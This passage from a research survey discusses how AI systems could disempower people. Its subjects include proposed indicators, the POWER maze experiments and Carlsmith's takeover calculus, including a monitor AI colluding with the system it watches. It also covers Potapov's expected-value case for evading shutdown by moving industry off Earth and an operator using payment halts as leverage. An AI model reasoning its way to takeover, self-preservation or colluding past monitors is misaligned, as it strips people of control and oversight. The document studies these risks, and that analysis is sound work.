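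| Area | Proposed indicator | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | National accounts credit an AI system's output to its owner |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | A director may simply sign what a system recommends |
| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | Approving a payment is not the same as checking it |
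| Culture | Share of widely consumed content that people mainly create | Many works have both human and AI contributors |
| Culture | How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | Depth is hard to compare between people |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Laws were hard to understand before AI |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Governments keep some of this secret |
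| Politics | How far democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Requires an estimate of what would have happened without them |

They also suggest tracking how a change in one area affects another, for example when companies use profits from AI to lobby against regulation.

Researchers have measured some of the things on the wider list. One is labour's share of income, a long-standing statistic that Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. Like the figure for employee pay given earlier, it leaves out income that reaches people in other ways. Kulveit and colleagues also call for tests of how well AI systems can persuade people and for monitoring of how deployed systems influence users. Hackenburg and colleagues ran such tests on political issues in their British experiments. The analysis of a week of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is an example of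 such monitoring for one assistant.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the effects they studied from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggest how those effects could lead to that loss. If people who defer to AI produce work faster, they may outcompete people who work alone, even though their work reflects their own values less. Economic and cultural work would then increasingly depart from what people value.

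Most of the proposed indicators measure how much AI does, not whether people could take the work back. Suppose AI systems make 60% of major corporate decisions in each of two countries. In one, boards often overrule the systems and have staff who could replace them within a week. In the other, nobody remembers how to do the work. The indicator is the same in both countries, but people in the first can secure much more for themselves. Analysts could learn about this difference by switching a system off for a day, in a few places at a time, and recording what still works. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence.

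### Dependence on many institutions

Guaranteed value, a worst-case measure, may seem to exaggerate how much people lose by relying on AI, because it also gives alarming results for the banks, hospitals and water companies they already depend on. If a city's water company did the worst it could, many residents might die, yet few people would call the residents powerless.

One difference is that institutions seldom all fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's resilience to having many parts that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a person follows advice on 90% of decisions, and any given adviser has a 1% chance of turning hostile:

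| Source of advice | Guarantee if one adviser turns hostile | Chance of losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser for everything | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| Nine unrelated advisers, each for 10% of decisions | 0.9 | 1 in a billion billion |
| Nine copies of one model that always turn hostile together | 0.1, because the others turn too | 1 in 100 |

The average loss is 0.9% in every row. If all nine advisers turned hostile, the guarantee would also be 0.1 in every row, so the arrangements are equal under a strict worst-case measure. A more useful measure would assume the worst only of parties that could plausibly act together. By that measure, depending on nine unrelated institutions is much safer than depending on one AI system, or on many that share a model.

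The people who work in an institution also limit the worst it will do. Engineers at the water company would refuse to poison their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about governments, which have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. A worst-case measure that ignores this will overstate how exposed people are to institutions today. But the overstatement will shrink as AI systems replace staff, unless those systems would also refuse.

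The loss also depends on how long the worst case would last. A bank's customers can often move their money within days, but Oberman's guarantee assumes that people's reliance stays the same. The measure therefore exaggerates the loss when people would quickly notice bad advice and could still manage without it. It is more accurate when the harm is hard to see or impossible to undo.

### The four test agents

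| Agent | What people lose if it does its worst | What they lose while it behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Some savings, if it sells suddenly and prices fall | Little or nothing |
| Payments operator | The ability to pay through its system, though they keep their money | Part of their guarantee, if they have no other way to pay |
| Adviser | Up to the value of the decisions on which they follow it, and more if mistakes are permanent | More of their guarantee as reliance grows, even if results improve |
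| Simulator | Nothing | Nothing |

People can improve their position against the payments operator without changing anything about the operator. If every household kept enough cash for two weeks and shops accepted it, the operator would do much less harm by stopping the system.

The adviser can also affect people who never consult it. If it sends all its users to the same clinic, other patients will wait longer, much as the bystander in the grid lost out to the user.

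If each of the billion users follows the adviser on 1% of decisions, each person's guaranteed value in Oberman's small example is still 0.99. But in the close election described earlier, a shift of one voter in a hundred was enough to change the winner. No single voter could have guaranteed that result, so no voter's guarantee fell by much when the adviser changed it. Oberman notes that his limit on the loss applies to one relationship, not to society as a whole. The public could therefore lose its say over who governs even though each person keeps nearly all of their guaranteed value.

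## When an AI's power becomes a lasting loss for humanity

Bales argues that even if AI systems gain power, it doesn't follow that people will lose it. The inference assumes that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and Bales argues that it fails because it uses "power" in two senses. Power-over (power over others) always has a losing side when it is illegitimate, because dominating requires someone to dominate. But the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power-to (the ability to do things), which need not have a losing side. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, while the patients she cures can do more as well.

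Bales describes two ways an AI system's power-to could still cause people to lose theirs. The system might use that power to gain power over people, either to use their labour or to prevent them from interfering. Or it might take or damage something they need without trying to control anyone. For example, a company that poisons a river for its own convenience reduces what people downstream can do, even if no one at the company has thought about them.

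### Conditions for a human loss

Both routes depend on the system's goals. A trading system that has to recommend or reject one share purchase within the next minute has little use for the world's resources. A system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, can always use more resources. It might treat even minor human interference as a threat, because any interference slightly reduces the total it can make. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such wide-ranging goals. Narrow goals reduce the danger but don't remove it, because many systems with small needs could together use up a resource.

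A goal can also be unintended without being dangerous. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to open chests but, in settings with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Nobody lost any power as a result. He argues that the case for expecting AI to disempower people requires much stronger misalignment. For example, a system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighs that harm.

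The second route also requires scarcity. Suppose a grid produces 100 units of electricity and AI systems start using 10. If they also build power stations that add 30, people end up with 120. But if the stations take ten years to build, people have only 90 in the meantime, so the same growth in AI power leaves people worse off for a decade and better off afterwards.

The first route works only in a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control people, and a very strong one may have no reason to, because it can do their work better and they pose no threat to it. Bales thinks the zone may not exist, since any system able to overpower humanity might already have no reason to. A system might also pass through the zone, disempower people for a while, and then leave them alone. The second route doesn't depend on this zone. A system that could use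 the land people live on has a reason to take it whether or not they are useful or dangerous.

Even a system in the middle range might prefer trade to force. War harms the winner too, and people under attack could try to shut the system down or ally with other AI systems. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. Having several AI systems therefore gives people more potential allies, but it also gives each system more trading partners to replace them with.

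Trade can also give one side power over the other. Critics have said this of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road lending. Suppose an AI system hires thousands of people at good wages for its own purposes. Bales discusses one view on which this is domination, because the system doesn't use its power for the workers' benefit, and another on which it isn't, because the workers benefit anyway.

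Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than humans and pursue power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Humans on Earth and AI systems in the galaxy

Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The systems might leave Earth alone because they have some minimal concern for people, or out of self-interest if people had weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

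People in this future could have good lives and govern themselves, so they would not be incapacitated. But they would have no say in most of what civilisation did, which Bales counts as disenfranchisement.

The size of the loss depends on the baseline. People today control nothing outside the solar system, so compared with the present they would have lost very little. But if they would otherwise have settled the galaxy, they would have lost nearly all the influence they could have had. Bales's definition uses the second baseline, because it concerns the influence humanity would otherwise have.

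He leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad the outcome is. That depends in part on whether the AI systems build something morally good, and on whether vast resources morally ought to go to good ends, in which case control of a single planet would fall far short. The answer may also differ before and after the AI systems exist. If they had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of the say once they existed, but it would not follow that people should create them.

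For measurement, it seems better to count the case as disempowerment and judge its value separately, because people's influence over the galaxy is the same whether the AI systems fill it with flourishing lives or with paperclips. A more practical reason to count it is that what people have kept may not last if their safety on Earth depends on the systems' goodwill or on old weapons remaining effective.

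### Experiments with two agents in a maze

Turner and colleagues' POWER measures one agent's power, so it can't show whether that agent's gain is someone else's loss. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) reported experiments that extended POWER to two agents, a simulated human and a simulated AI system moving around a grid.

The human agent learned first, finding the best way to act for each of many random goals while the AI system moved at random. The researchers then froze the human agent's behaviour and trained the AI system to pursue its own random goals alongside it. They chose this order because they assumed a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that human behaviour would seem fixed. Each agent's POWER was the average future reward it could expect once both had finished learning.

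The maze had 31 open squares, so the two agents could be arranged in 31 × 31 = 961 ways. To measure competition, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the arrangements. A correlation of 1 would mean that arrangements giving one agent more POWER always gave the other more too, and −1 would mean that they always gave the other less. The agents' goals were unrelated, with a correlation of 0.

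| | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in every case, so the agents tended to compete for position even though their goals were unrelated. In one pair of arrangements with short-sighted agents that could share squares, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI system stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it had more options.

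When agents were not allowed to share a square, short-sighted agents both did worse side by side, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart. Far-sighted AI systems, however, could benefit from getting in the human's way, and they had the most POWER when they could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

The trapping result is better evidence of competition than the correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 for agents that could share squares, because trapping someone in a corridor physically takes away their options. Those two correlations result from an assumption about goals. The researchers gave each agent a separate random reward for every arrangement of both agents, so the human cared where the AI system stood even when it was not in the way. If agents that could share squares had each cared only about their own square,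 neither could have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation would have been exactly 0.

A correlation also doesn't measure how much anyone loses. It could be −1 even if the human's best and worst positions differed by a thousandth of a point. Because the human's behaviour was fixed, the human never learned to avoid the corridor. Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and says a systematic study would be needed.

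Harris's company, Gladstone AI, released the software as POWERplay so that others could run such experiments. Yang and colleagues later used empowerment to study the same question in their grid with a user and a bystander, and proved a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. Suppose a trained assistant makes ten more moves that help the user but harm the bystander than a reference assistant does, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If everything else the trained assistant does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 1 bit, the bystander ends up at least 1 bit worse off than with the reference assistant. The proof is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it draws attention to how often an assistant makes such moves, which depends on its training as well as its surroundings.

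### Decisive strategic advantage and global vulnerability

None of these experiments identifies a point at which the loss becomes total. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system has it if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay by Carlsmith, explains why so many arguments about AI risk start from this extreme. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued work for people at 60. It gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people treat it well enough to raise the 60 to 95, the chance has to be above 95%, but a system that is 99% certain to succeed would still gain by trying. Rules such as "never lie" would also restrain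 such a system less, because some of its many possible routes to power would probably break no rule. As with Tarsney's near-absolute power, an agent's behavior is easier to predict when almost nothing stands in its way.

Carlsmith thinks a first superintelligent system could plausibly have such an advantage, especially if progress were very fast, but he does not assume it. Other AI systems nearly as capable would probably exist by then, and people could use them to guard against it. Because that protection depends on the AI systems doing the guarding, he defines a broader danger, a global vulnerability condition, in which humanity stays in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power, because active efforts to restrain them succeed, or because of some combination of the two.

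A vulnerability is local if a failure would cause limited harm, as when a system could resist retraining but couldn't escape from the company's computers. It is global if a failure would have a real chance of leading to a full and irrecoverable loss of control. This can happen in three ways:

| Who seeks power | How people could lose control | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One system | It escapes and takes over alone | It needs enough power to overcome everyone else |
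| Several systems acting together | One system is supposed to monitor another but approves its harmful actions | They must be able to cooperate and have reason to share the gains |
| Several systems acting separately | One company's system rebels, people turn to a second company's system for help, and that one rebels too | The second must rebel before people have dealt with the first |

In the last two cases, no single system needs a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose five companies each run a powerful system, and people can cope if any two rebel but not if three do, so no system could take over alone. If each has an independent 10% chance of rebelling this year, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%. If they share a flaw that makes either all of them rebel or none, that chance is 10%. Someone who assessed each system separately would find no global power, whether or not the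 systems shared the flaw.

Carlsmith points out that these scenarios also need more explanation than a takeover by one system. Several systems have to be misaligned, and those that cooperate must prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people. If they rebel separately, a long gap between rebellions gives people time to find and fix the problem.

Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which describes what one agent could do, global vulnerability describes what humanity's position depends on. It can therefore exist while people still make every important decision and all AI systems obey them, and even while security measures work perfectly, if a system could escape and take over without those measures. This resembles a low guaranteed value for humanity as a whole, in that people may be doing well but could lose everything if something else changed. Carlsmith requires only a non-trivial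 chance of catastrophe and sets no figure, so analysts could disagree about when the condition begins. He expects humanity to reach it if AI development continues on its current course.

### Permanence and the cost of reversal

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost effective influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. People who lost control for a year and then recovered it would not meet the second condition. People can also keep official authority after losing effective influence. For example, a parliament could continue passing laws about AI systems after it had lost any practical way to enforce them.

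Whether a means of recovery is realistic depends largely on what people would have to give up to use it. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that measures like Dahl's leave out two costs: what A has to give up to gain or use power over B, and what B loses by refusing to comply, which he called the strength of A's power. Suppose one employer gets a worker to come in on Sunday by paying a $300 bonus, and another does it by threatening to fire the worker. Both have the same effect on the worker's behaviour, but the second employer can repeat its demand every week without spending anything. The worker could refuse more easily if another job were available, because they would then lose less by being fired.

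Harsanyi developed a different measure of strength for cases where each side can put pressure on the other. This may be true of an AI system and the people who run it, if the people can switch it off and it can disrupt something they need.

Applying his proposal to an AI system's power would mean asking who could remove that power, how much effort and harm this would involve, and for how long they will be able to do it. The harm includes the loss of the system's services and any damage it does in response. The people able to act may not be those who suffer most from the system's power, so they may not remove it even if doing so would take little effort and cause little harm. For example, a company might keep a profitable system running even if the public would lose almost nothing by its removal.

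Removing the system also may not undo what it has done. In an exchange about his experiments, Harris suggests that an AI system with one overriding aim would first gather POWER and then use it up. If it turned everything within reach into paperclips, it would have no options left and therefore zero POWER, but people would have lost everything permanently. An analyst therefore has to measure what people can recover as well as how long the AI system stays powerful.

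Discounting can make a permanent loss that begins late look small. Heitzig and Potham require their measure of human power to rise when people have the same power earlier instead of later. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, a permanent loss that starts in 100 years counts only about 5% as much as the same loss starting today. Discounting may be sensible for a system that should help people soon, but it is a poor way to compare permanent losses.

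### Moving beyond human control peacefully

An AI system can make its power harder to reverse without attacking anyone. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that an advanced system might prefer to build its own industry in space. He starts from Saklakov's model, in which people might shut a system down at any step, and the system can end that risk by accepting the losses of a confrontation.

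Suppose each step of operation is worth 1 to the system, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and people have a 10% chance of shutting the system down after each step. If the system accepts this risk, its expected discounted value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Without the risk, it would be 10. The system therefore gains from a confrontation that removes the risk if the confrontation reduces that value by less than 4.7. If the chance of shutdown is only 1%, the expected value of accepting the risk is about 9.2, and the system gains only if the confrontation reduces the value by less than 0.8.

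Potapov argues that a system could lower this risk by gradually moving its computers, energy and factories to somewhere like Mars. Early on, it would depend on Earth for precision parts, and a fight would cut off the supply, so cooperation would be the faster route to independence. With much better robotics, he thinks such a project might be nearly feasible over several decades to a century.

Potapov's argument gives a reason to expect less conflict, but every step that makes the system safer from shutdown also makes its power harder to reverse. Once the chance of shutdown reaches zero, people can no longer remove the system. He does not claim to solve alignment, but suggests that early cooperation would give people more time to oversee the system. That helps only if they find and correct any misalignment in that time. Otherwise, peaceful trade could lead to a future like the one Bales describes,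 in which people keep Earth but have no say in the rest of the galaxy.

### The payments operator and the adviser

An agent's reach, meaning how many people it affects and in how many areas of life, is a poor guide to how easily those people could end its power. The table gives two versions each of the payments operator and the adviser, and each agent has the same reach in both versions.

| Agent | Who could remove its power | Cost of doing so | How long the chance lasts |
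|---|---|---|---|
| Payments operator, with no backup | Banks and the government | Two months without normal payments | While people can still build another system |
| Payments operator, with a working backup | Banks and the government | About a day of disruption | While people maintain the backup |
| Adviser, after one month | Its users or the company that runs it | Some inconvenience | Until people come to depend on it |
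| Adviser, after twenty years | Perhaps a few institutions that still work without it | Years of relearning, with some effects beyond repair | Possibly already over |

Suppose one country relies on the operator for payments. A halt costs the country $1 billion a day, and a replacement takes 60 days and $2 billion to build. If the operator halts payments as soon as work on the replacement begins, removing the operator costs $62 billion. Officials might reasonably put up with a lot to avoid that. If they have already built a backup that takes a day to start, removing the operator costs $1 billion. The strength of its power, in Harsanyi's terms, has then fallen sharply, though it still runs the same system for the same people.

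Carrying out its threat to halt payments would also make the operator less secure, because people would then have little reason to spare it.

After one month, the adviser has far wider reach than the operator because a billion users can ask it about anything. But these users still remember how they managed without it, so they could stop using it without much difficulty. For now, its broad power is easier to reverse than the narrower power of an operator without a backup.

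After twenty years, the company could still switch off the adviser in an afternoon. This would end its influence on new decisions but would not restore skills that people had lost or reverse the elections it had swayed. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. By this standard, losing the ability to plan a train journey alone matters little, but someone who can no longer tell good advice from bad has lost a skill they need to decide whether to keep the adviser.

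Users may also be unable to restore the public's influence by leaving the adviser one at a time, because one person leaving would hardly ever change an election. Enough people would have to leave together, and many might ask the adviser whether to leave, so it could influence their decision.
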